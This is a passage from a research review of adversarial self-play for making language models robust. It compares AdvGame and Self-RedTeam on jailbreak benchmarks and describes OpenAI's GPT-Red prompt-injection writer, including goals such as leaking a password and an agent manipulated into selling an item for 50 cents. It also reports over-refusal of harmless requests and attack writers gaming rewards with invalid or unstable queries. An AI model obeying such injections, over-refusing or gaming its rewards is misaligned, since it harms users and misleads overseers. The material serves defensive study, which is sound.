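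AdvGame therefore gives the writer its own goal, which is to make the target comply when the seed is harmful and deflect when it is harmless. Both players do badly if the target produces gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam than Paulus and colleagues imply. WildGuard labels harm and refusal, and gibberish is usually neither harmful nor a refusal. If the target answered a harmless request with gibberish, it would earn the full $h+f$, which is the writer's worst result. If it answered a harmful request with gibberish, it would earn $h-f$ instead of the $h+f$ it would earn by refusing, so the writer would gain something, but much less than from a harmful answer. The problem is more serious where the target's reward is a score for overall quality.

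AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways that matter more. The writer and target have separate weights. The judge compares two replies to the same query and picks the better one instead of scoring each reply separately, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them. To train the writer, the judge compares two rewritten queries along with the replies they drew, and a rewrite that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it. The writer and target both learn from these comparisons through direct preference optimisation.

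The training samples are also *off-policy*, meaning they come from a model other than the one being trained. AdvGame generates them with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so one bad update has less effect on the next batch of data.

Paulus and colleagues compared the two systems, using GPT-4o to judge whether replies were harmful. The first three rows of the table use fixed sets of disguised requests. PAIR and GCG create new attacks for each model. PAIR revises its prompts in ordinary language, while GCG uses the model's internals to search for strings of text that often look meaningless. All figures are percentages, and lower is better except in the last row.

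| Test | Qwen2.5-7B original | Qwen Self-RedTeam | Qwen AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B original | Llama Self-RedTeam | Llama AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
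| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

AdvGame is clearly ahead against attacks in readable language, except for the DAN result for Llama. It has no lead against GCG, whose strings the query writer never learns to imitate. The improvement has little downside for Qwen. For Llama, the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answers drops by 29 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "slightly decreased compliance". On XSTest, however, the trained Llama answers slightly more harmless requests than the original Llama.

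Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%, but the checkpoint they released shows no improvement in this comparison. The two papers used different judges and criteria, which may explain the discrepancy. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues had to train the Self-RedTeam model themselves from the published code, and it refused far more harmless requests than the original paper reports.

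AdvGame was also allowed far more computing time than Self-RedTeam. Its runs could last up to 48 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors (768 processor-hours), while Self-RedTeam's took two to four hours on four of the same processors (8 to 16 processor-hours). AdvGame's judge for the Qwen experiments was also larger, with 32 billion parameters compared with Self-RedTeam's 7 billion. These differences, rather than AdvGame's design, may explain some of its lead.

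Experiments that remove one part of AdvGame at a time are more informative. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Writer learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Samples come from the current weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

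Training the writer halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Comparing replies in pairs and sampling from averaged weights both mattered more. A target trained with both features against an almost untrained writer was far more robust than Self-RedTeam in the same tests.

Paulus and colleagues list no ablation with a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so their argument about nonsense is still untested. The nearest evidence comes from a version trained with GRPO on numerical scores, which keeps AdvGame's payoffs and separate weights but otherwise resembles Self-RedTeam. Attacks on it succeeded 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The new payoffs or the separate weights may have helped, but the judge and the budget also changed.

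### One set of weights or two?

Sharing weights saves memory because the training program stores and updates only one model. Zheng and colleagues list the need to train two models as a limitation of GPO. Self-RedTeam needs no more memory than training the target alone, but without the chat examples it takes 44% to 48% longer. A shared model might also learn to recognize disguised attacks by writing them, though none of these papers tests that.

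However, the two roles pull the same parameters in different directions. Let $J(\theta_W,\theta_T)$ be the target's expected reward when the writer has parameters $\theta_W$ and the target $\theta_T$. With separate weights, the writer moves down its own gradient of $J$ and the target moves up its own. With shared weights, there is one update for both:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_T}J-\nabla_{\theta_W}J\big)\Big|_{\theta_W=\theta_T=\theta}.$$

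This update is zero whenever the two gradients are equal, even if neither gradient is zero. A shared model can therefore stop learning at a point where each role could still improve if it had its own weights. Such a point isn't an equilibrium in the theorem's sense because, in the theorem, each player can change its strategy alone. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the two roles' advantages separately so that one model could learn from opposite rewards.

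Safety training can also make a model a poor attack writer. Llama-3.1-8B refuses to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a version without its safety training as the writer and kept the ordinary version as the target. This isn't possible when one model is used for both roles. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama without its safety training in both roles, and the success rate of attacks against it on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1% to 24.0%. But it ended less safe than the ordinary Llama after the same training, and it answered only 80.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

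The strongest reason for separate weights is that the developer can keep the writer private. A shared model has learned to write attacks, and a user who reproduces the writer's instructions may be able to get it to write them. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a target. Sharing weights makes sense on a small research budget, but the memory it saves hardly seems worth that risk for a model that many people will use.

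### Training against many targets at once

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published system of this kind, for which OpenAI chose separate models. GPT-Red is a query writer that specialises in *prompt injection*. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. In a direct prompt injection, a user writes a message meant to override the instructions of the company that runs the service.

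GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5 model. Each round has seven steps.

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one target from a pool.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives the writer a goal, such as making the target leak a password.
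3. The writer drafts an attack, tries it on the target, revises it, and submits a final version. Only the final version counts.
4. The program checks that the attack is valid, and gives a reward of zero if it isn't.
5. It inserts the attack into the task and lets the target continue from there.
6. It computes a reward for each model.
7. It updates both models by reinforcement learning.

The validity checks limit the writer to what a realistic outside attacker could do. The writer may change one tool's output or a few unimportant files, but not the user's instructions to the agent. Ordinary code and language models enforce these limits, along with restrictions on length and format. GPT-Red also trains to some extent on requests for harmful information. In these, the writer could cheat by including the forbidden material in its prompt and asking for a translation. The program rejects such prompts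 because the user would learn nothing new from the reply.

The rewards are often asymmetric, which discourages the target from over-refusing or producing nonsense. In an indirect injection, the writer succeeds only if the target does what the hidden instruction demands. To succeed, the target must ignore that instruction and finish the user's task. If it stops working or produces gibberish, neither model succeeds. In direct injections, where a program can check whether the target broke its instructions, the two rewards are often exact opposites.

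Wallace and colleagues tested whether training the writer helps in smaller experiments on direct injections, with a small GPT-5 model as the target. One target faced a frozen writer, another faced a frozen writer that could try out its drafts, and a third faced a writer trained in self-play. The third improved fastest and ended up the most robust to held-out attacks. This result agrees with AdvGame's ablation, and the comparison is better than Self-RedTeam's because every target was trained against disguised attacks.

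They also ran saved versions of the writer against earlier and later versions of the target. Later writers were better against nearly every version. If the models had merely been swapping specialities, like the invented assistant with its terse and rambling requests, later writers should have lost the ability to beat some earlier targets. Writers that trained against a fixed target did well against that target and worse against others.

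Using a pool of targets was important because, in early runs with a single target, the writer often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When several targets are robust in different ways, no single attack works on all of them, so the writer has to probe each one for its weakness. In one run with nine frozen targets, attacks the writer designed for one target often failed on the others.

In a simulated competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, the finished writer, GPT-Red, found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to an accompanying post, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Part of that gap comes from practising on the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and did considerably better when it could try out its drafts. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office,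 and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

### What GPT-5.6 gained from it

GPT-Red trained against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and not against GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI wanted to protect. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections and added them to GPT-5.6's training tasks, so GPT-Red stayed fixed while GPT-5.6 trained on them. GPT-Red and its targets still adapted to each other, but more slowly, from one product to the next, because OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the post.

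To make the test harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one succeeded against a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some data sets, and the whole domain of coding agents, from training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the held-out set. Because of scoring errors, even a perfect model would score below 100% on some of these sets.

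In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the scenarios of the human competition and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 50% figure, because the held-out sets contain only attacks that had already worked on other models, whereas the exercise counts every attempt. A real attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 25 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. On the other hand, the exercise left out the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products.

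GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition, after Wallace and colleagues corrected one scoring error. The largest change was in resistance to attacks that imitate the target's private reasoning, a type discovered by an early version of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In its post, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It also reports no loss in tests of over-refusal and general ability, but gives no figures for them.

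These are the best results for any production model discussed here, but they don't show how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many ways, and the paper doesn't report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The exercise also used the same writer that had supplied the training data, and a new writer trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. The models just before GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, yet GPT-Red could still break nearly all of them.

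## Does theory say the two models will settle down?

Theorems guarantee that the two models have a resting point. Only some training methods provably reach it, and the proofs rely on conditions that language models don't meet.

Papers in this area use "convergence" to mean different things. The weakest claim is that an equilibrium exists. A stronger one is that the average of all the strategies played so far approaches an equilibrium. A developer usually wants the newest model, the one that goes to users, to approach an equilibrium, and neither of the other claims implies that it will.

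### A game with two kinds of query

Suppose a query writer can send queries of kind A or kind B, and the target is too small to master both. The table gives the share of queries that the target fails.

| | Target trained on A | Target trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Writer sends A | 10% | 50% |
| Writer sends B | 60% | 20% |

Suppose the target is first trained on A. The writer does best by sending B, and the target fails 60% of the time. The target retrains on B, and failures fall to 20%. The writer switches to A, and failures rise to 50%. The target retrains on A, and failures fall to 10%. This returns the game to its starting point, so if both models keep making their best possible reply, the failure rate cycles through 60%, 20%, 50% and 10% forever.

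The equilibrium is a pair of mixtures. If the writer sends A with probability $w$, the two targets fail at the rates

$$10w+60(1-w)=60-50w \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50w+20(1-w)=20+30w.$$

Both failure rates are 35% at $w=\tfrac12$, so the target gains nothing by preferring one specialisation. If the target uses its A-trained version with probability $t$, queries of kind A succeed at a rate of $50-40t$ and queries of kind B at $20+40t$. Both rates are 35% at $t=\tfrac38$. The value of the game is therefore a 35% failure rate, with the writer splitting its queries evenly between the two kinds and the target using its A-trained version 3/8 of the time.

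The theorems of von Neumann and Nash guarantee an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. They apply to neural networks because weights stored at limited precision have finitely many settings. But the equilibrium may require a player to choose at random among several networks, so there may be no single network that is an equilibrium strategy. In the example, neither specialised target is an equilibrium strategy. The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam assumes the models are already at an equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether training reaches one.

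### Training on everything so far

One remedy is *fictitious play*, which George Brown published in 1951. Each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. The target trains on all past queries with equal weight instead of on only the newest batch. The writer trains against a random draw from all past versions of the target, so the developer has to keep the old checkpoints.

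Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If the writer in the example above opens with A against the A-trained target, and each player repeats its last choice when its options are tied, then after 100 rounds the writer has sent A 43 times and the target has been the A specialist 41 times. The best writer gets a failure rate of 36.4% against that mixture of targets, and the best target has a failure rate of 32.9% on that mixture of queries. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is the *duality gap*, which is zero only at equilibrium.

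The individual models, however, don't settle. The target is a B specialist in rounds 32 to 63, an A specialist in rounds 64 to 87, and a B specialist again for the next 48 rounds. The swings get longer as the history grows, because it takes more new queries to shift the average. A developer who stopped at round 100 and released the newest model would get a B specialist that fails half of all A queries. Using the average strategy would mean keeping all 100 checkpoints and drawing one at random for each query. Averaging their weights would produce a different model, without the same guarantee.

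Both players also need the memory. If the target trains on all past queries but the writer trains only against the newest target, the target in this example divides its time equally between the two specialisations instead of splitting it 3/8 and 5/8. A writer that sends only B then makes the averaged target fail 40% of the time.

Even the averages can take a very long time to settle. Robinson's argument shows that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds when the players have $m$ and $n$ actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is $t^{-1/2}$, which would mean that 100 times as many rounds cut the gap by a factor of ten. Daskalakis and Pan refuted a strong form of this conjecture in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example needed an adversary to break ties between equally good actions.

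Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed that loophole with a game of ten actions per player. No ties occur after the first step, and the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. The game is built from rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play repeats each action in longer and longer runs. Wang couples three copies so that playing one undoes progress made in another. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to rates as slow as $t^{-1/k}$ for any $k$, using $(k+1)^2-5$ actions, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. With 76 actions, cutting the gap by a factor of ten can take 100 million times as many rounds. These are worst cases, and some families of games reach Karlin's rate. But a query writer has far more than 76 possible queries, and most training loops run for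 only a few rounds.

Robinson's theorem that fictitious play converges also requires the game to be zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts that in 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium. Validity penalties and quality bonuses can make a query game non-zero-sum, and then the theorem no longer applies.

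The cycle ends if one model can learn both kinds of query. Suppose some setting of the target's weights fails 10% of A and 20% of B. That setting is a best reply to any mixture of the two, so the target stays there. The writer sends B, and the value drops to 20%. A compromise that fails 30% of each kind also lowers the value, to 30%. It is the target's best choice whenever A makes up between a third and 60% of the training queries. But a target that trains only on the newest batch, all A or all B, would still switch from the compromise to specialising in one kind. So keeping old queries is useful even when the model has some spare capacity.

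### Why the newest model can keep moving

Real models don't jump to a best reply. They take gradient steps, and even the simplest game shows how these can fail. Let $f(x,y)=xy$, where the writer controls $x$ and wants $f$ small, and the target controls $y$ and wants it large. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates are

$$x'=x-0.1y,\qquad y'=y+0.1x,$$

and therefore

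$$x'^2+y'^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step moves the pair further from equilibrium. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

With alternating updates, the target updates using the writer's new $x$, so $y'=y+0.1x'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-0.1xy$ then stays constant, and the pair $(x,y)$ moves around a nearly circular ellipse about once every 63 steps. Its average position approaches $(0,0)$, although the pair itself does not converge.

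The *extragradient* method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original position. In this game it gives

$$x'=0.99x-0.1y,\qquad y'=0.99y+0.1x,$$

which multiplies the squared distance by $0.99^2+0.1^2=0.9901$. The newest pair now converges.

Another remedy is to change the game by adding $\tfrac{0.2}{2}(x^2-y^2)$ to $f$, which penalizes each player for moving away from zero. Simultaneous updates become $x'=0.98x-0.1y$ and $y'=0.98y+0.1x$, and the squared distance from zero shrinks to $0.98^2+0.1^2=0.9704$ times its previous value at each step.

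| Update | Factor on squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.01 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | no steady change | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.9901 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with penalty | 0.9704 | 0.22 |

The difference between average and newest model matters for published guarantees. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse a form of self-play in which a language model learns to imitate expert answers while competing with its own earlier versions. There is no query writer. The opponent is a reward function that tries to score the expert's answers above the model's. Their abstract states that this training converges to its equilibrium. Their theorem bounds the duality gap after $K$ rounds by a multiple of $1/\sqrt{K}$, but for the averages

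$$\bar\pi=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\pi^k,\qquad \bar r=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r^k.$$

The algorithm returns the last model, $\pi^{K+1}$, which the theorem doesn't cover. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves a last-model guarantee to future work.

A case with two possible answers shows that the gap in the proof could matter. If the expert gives the first answer with probability $p^*$, the model gives it with probability $p$, and the reward function scores it $d$ points above the other, the payoff in their game is $(p^*-p)\,d$. This is $xy$ with $x=p^*-p$ and $y=d$, so the payoff alone does not stop the model and reward function from circling the equilibrium at $p=p^*$ and $d=0$. The squared penalty on rewards in their practical method may well pull them towards it, but the theorem treats the penalty only as a limit on the size of the reward. Their main experiments also run for three rounds,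 and $1/\sqrt3$ is still 0.58.

### What a KL penalty changes

The penalty in the $xy$ game works like the KL penalties in language-model training. Both give each player's problem some curvature, so the two players no longer keep overshooting the solution. But the $xy$ penalty happens to be centred on the equilibrium, whereas a KL penalty is centred on the model the developer started from.

If the writer's penalty is centred on $x=1$ instead of $x=0$, the equilibrium moves from $(0,0)$ to about $(0.04,\,0.19)$, and training converges reliably to this new point. A stronger penalty makes the two models converge faster but moves the equilibrium further from $(0,0)$.

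Some of that movement is desirable, since the penalty on the writer is partly meant to keep queries in ordinary language. It is less desirable in safety training, because a target at the equilibrium of the penalised game is prepared for writers that are penalised for straying from a reference model, and real attackers face no such penalty.

Resetting the reference can remove the displacement. In the example, if both penalties are re-centred on the point where training settled, the next resting point is about 0.04 from the true equilibrium, down from 0.2. Wang, Ma and colleagues use this idea in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2025) and prove that the newest model approaches the equilibrium of the original game. In their game, two models answer the same prompt and human preferences decide the winner.

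### Methods that come with proofs

With *two-time-scale updates*, one player learns so much faster than the other that it has always nearly finished adapting to the slower player's current strategy. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved that GANs trained this way converge to a local equilibrium, where neither player can benefit from a small change to its own strategy. The proof requires smooth gradients, step sizes that shrink at suitable rates, and a fast player that settles on a stable response whenever the slow player is held fixed.

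The $xy$ game violates the last condition, because for any fixed $x$ other than zero, $y$ can grow forever. With steps of 0.01 for $x$ and 0.1 for $y$, the players still spiral outwards, only more slowly. Subtracting $0.1y^2$ from $f$ fixes this. The fast player then settles at $y=5x$, so the slow player faces a slope of $5x$ and $x$ shrinks to zero. For a query game, the condition means training the target almost to completion after every small change in the writer, which takes a lot of compute.

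*Optimistic* methods try to anticipate the opponent's next move by stepping along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. On $xy$ with a step size of 0.1, this eventually multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 0.9899 per step. That is almost the same rate as extragradient, but it takes one gradient per step instead of two. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a version that works on probabilities, the newest strategy approaches an equilibrium of the original, unpenalised game. After an initial phase, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per step.

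The result assumes that some equilibrium gives every available action a positive probability. The game with two kinds of query meets this condition, but a game over all possible texts almost certainly doesn't. At such an equilibrium, the target would give each possible answer some of the time, including gibberish, and all of these answers would have to score equally well.

*Nash-MD*, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), is another method for two models that answer the same prompt. At each step, the model improves against a blend of its current policy and a fixed reference policy. The newest policy provably approaches the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game if the preference probabilities are exact and the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers. Both players in Nash-MD do the same job, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly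 to a writer and a target.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, come closest to fictitious play. The method keeps a population of models for each side, plays every pair to fill in a payoff table, and solves the table exactly. It then trains a new best reply to the solution, adds it to the population and repeats. Suppose it starts the two-kinds game with a writer that sends A and a target trained on A. The first new writer sends B. In the table's solution the writer now sends B, so the first new target is trained on B. Once all four cells are filled in, the solution is the exact equilibrium and no further reply helps.

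In a finite game, this process must end at an equilibrium if every training run finds a true best reply, but it may have to add a great many strategies first. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of strategies as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze the highest-rated single model from a PSRO run and trained a new opponent against it with PPO. The opponent won 97% of the time on one side of the game and 88% on the other. The frozen model may have lost so often because it was used without the rest of the mixture, which would also make a single specialist from the two-kinds game do badly. Imperfect best replies could also explain those figures.

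### What carries over to language models

Part of the theory does fit this game, because the target's expected reward is linear in the writer's probabilities over queries and linear in the target's probabilities over answers. In terms of these probabilities, the game has the same simple structure as the examples above and the same tendency to cycle.

As with GANs, though, training adjusts the weights instead of those probabilities, and the payoff is neither convex nor concave in the weights. There may be no setting of the weights that produces an even mixture of two targets' answers, and a step that would move the probabilities towards a solution if they were adjusted directly may move them elsewhere when the weights are adjusted instead. At best, the proofs describe what happens close to a solution.

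Gradients estimated from samples are noisy. If each gradient in the penalised $xy$ game has a random error with standard deviation 1, the pair stops approaching the equilibrium and hovers about 0.8 away from it. Smaller steps or larger batches reduce this distance but make training slower or more expensive. Most of the proofs also assume a fixed, known payoff, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out for preference games. In practice, every payoff comes from a costly comparison that the learner has to choose to make.

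An imperfect judge causes a different problem, because the game may settle on the wrong outcome. Suppose a third kind of query gets past the validity gate and the judge always marks it as a failure. The writer's best strategy is then to send only that kind of query, whatever the target does. The cycle disappears and both models stop changing, but the target learns nothing. The training curve can be stable even in this case, so stability alone is a poor sign of success.

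The proofs that use best replies also have the problem that training may not find those replies. No reinforcement-learning run searches all possible queries, and the query writer usually finds good tricks that are similar to ones it already knows. The two models can therefore stop improving even though a better reply exists, because neither run finds it.

### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* measures what a stopped training run might hide. Let $F(\pi_W,\pi_T)$ be the target's expected failure rate and $v$ the value of the game. The exploitability of a target is

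$$\max_{\pi_W}F(\pi_W,\pi_T)-v.$$

In the two-kinds game, the A specialist has an exploitability of 25 points, the B specialist 15, and the equilibrium mixture zero. For language models, nobody knows $v$ or can compute the maximum. Researchers instead freeze the target, train a new opponent against it, and report how often that opponent wins. The best possible opponent would win at least that often.

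The win rate between the two models in training doesn't show whether they have reached equilibrium. In the fictitious-play example, the failure rate stays at exactly 20% from round 88 to round 110 because the writer keeps sending B to a target that has just specialised in B. A new writer could raise it to 50% at once by sending A. Averaging over time doesn't help either. In the pure cycle, the failure rates of 60%, 20%, 50% and 10% average 35%, which is exactly the value of the game, even though the models are never at equilibrium. A flat curve may also mean that both models are improving at the same pace, or that the writer is stuck.

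Playing saved versions against each other is more informative, and for GPT-Red it gave no sign of simple cycling. Wallace and colleagues also saw more complex attacks, such as imitations of the target's reasoning, emerge only late in training. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed attack and defence programs for a simulated car through only eight generations. New attacks beat earlier defences, countermeasures reversed some of those losses, and some failures persisted. A single run this short isn't enough to distinguish a cycle from slow progress.

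But even a model that beats every past opponent may lose to a new one. Likewise, a model that withstands a fixed set of test prompts may fail on others. Paulus and colleagues found that attacks that adapt to each model generally succeeded more often against their models than fixed prompts did.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The most direct test of whether repeated adversarial training removes exploits comes from Go, where the rules decide the winner, so no judge model is needed. KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing itself. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a plan that amateurs can see coming. The adversary plays so poorly otherwise that amateurs beat it.

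Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to train this weakness away in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In each of nine rounds, KataGo first trained against the latest frozen adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. The adversary then trained only against the improved KataGo, until it won most games or reached its compute limit. KataGo's training data, by contrast, covered all the earlier rounds.

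By the usual signs, this worked. Each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time when it could examine 256 positions per move (called *visits*). With enough search, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too. Each adversary did better against older versions of KataGo than against newer ones, and none of these results suggested a cycle.

The final KataGo was still exploitable. The last adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as KataGo, won 42% of games against it even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. With less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It also learned to capture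 rings.

The defence did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games and had stopped improving, whereas the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo 97% of the time at the same setting. Another adversary, started from the original one, also failed at high visits. The nine rounds therefore protected KataGo well against new adversaries when it had time to search, but much less against the adversary that had trained alongside it.

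An adversary's low win rate can be misleading. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they faced, so a developer who stopped there might have thought the problem solved. But the final adversary beat those versions too, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck and that the defences were no stronger.

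In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer suggests why new exploits kept appearing. Rings vary in size, in what they enclose and in how many free points surround them, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Ordinary self-play rarely produces them. An adversary finds one or two that work and gains little by searching further, so each round of training repairs one or two flaws and leaves the others. The query writer's problem of limited search therefore also arises in Go, where scoring is perfect. Similarly, training a tool-use assistant against a query writer that always asks about coats would leave most of the assistant's other flaws in place.

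Finding attacks also took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to produce varied attacks with less compute, or using methods such as PSRO, which they didn't test.

Changing the network instead of the training has had mixed results. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, and a retrained adversary still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs and cut the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and trained no new adversary against the combined network, so its robustness, as measured by exploitability, is untested. No later study appears to have repeated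 the nine-round experiment with a larger or more varied set of attackers.

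## What makes the training collapse, and what steadies it?

Further training can erase a loop's earlier gains. Three rounds of R-Zero, the mathematics loop described earlier, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 42.58% to 49.07%, but a fourth lowered it to 46.52%. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) continued to a fifth round, and the average fell to 42.9%, nearly its starting level.

Larger models hold out longer. Huang and colleagues, who built R-Zero, found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. The majority-vote labels are an obvious suspect, because they get less accurate every round. But label accuracy alone doesn't predict the decline. The small model got worse on labels that were 53.4% correct, while the larger one still improved on labels that were 48.8% correct and declined only at 42.2%. (Huang and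 colleagues quote 70.6% for the small model, but that figure belongs to the round that produced its best version.)

Other researchers blame bad queries in the training data, an objective that changes whenever the target learns, or a loss of variety. These explanations are compatible, and each has led to different remedies.

### Bad queries in the training data

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied bad queries by switching off the validity gate in a loop that otherwise worked. Qwen3-4B-Base plays both roles, producing a Python function and an input as the writer and predicting the program's output as the target. The writer's reward is one minus the target's pass rate, estimated from eight fresh answers. The gate runs each program twice and admits it to the training pool only if it finishes with the same output both times. With the gate off, every response the system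 can parse enters the pool.

Pu and colleagues also varied what counts as a correct answer. A *grounded* target is rewarded for matching the program's real output. A *self-agreeing* target answers each query 16 times, and each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it, whether or not it is correct. For the writer, they measured the pass rate against either the real output (grounded) or the output the writer claimed (ungrounded). With the gate on or off, these choices make eight combinations. They ran seven, leaving out the gated run with an ungrounded writer and a grounded target.

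| Gate | Writer's pass rate measured against | Target rewarded for matching | Python accuracy | Twin-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | real output | real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | real output | its other answers | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | writer's claim | its other answers | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | writer's claim | real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
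| Off | real output | its other answers | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | writer's claim | its other answers | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the twin task. Every Python run with the gate learned, while every Python run without it ended with accuracy below 0.01, including the one in which both rewards were truthful.

Even an accurate reward is misleading when a query has no stable answer. Suppose the writer produces a program that puts five words into a set, turns the set into a list and prints it. Python may order the words differently on each run, so the recorded output is only one of many possible outputs. A target that understands the program perfectly will still usually fail to match it, and the writer will earn nearly the maximum reward. Pu and colleagues report that the ungated pool filled up with programs whose output depended on random ordering,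 on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects.

This explains why the target stopped learning, but not quite why it fell from 14% to almost nothing. The shared weights may be part of the reason, since every update that made the writer better at producing unpredictable programs also changed the target.

The twin task tests whether Python itself caused the collapse. It uses a small invented language with 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and two integer variables. Any expression that runs always gives the same single integer. Without the gate, a grounded target stayed near its starting accuracy instead of collapsing, because the language already ruled out queries with unstable answers. The gate may still have helped it learn, since the fully grounded run reached 0.61 with the gate and 0.50 without. But the test had only 150 expressions, so chance could produce differences of several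 points.

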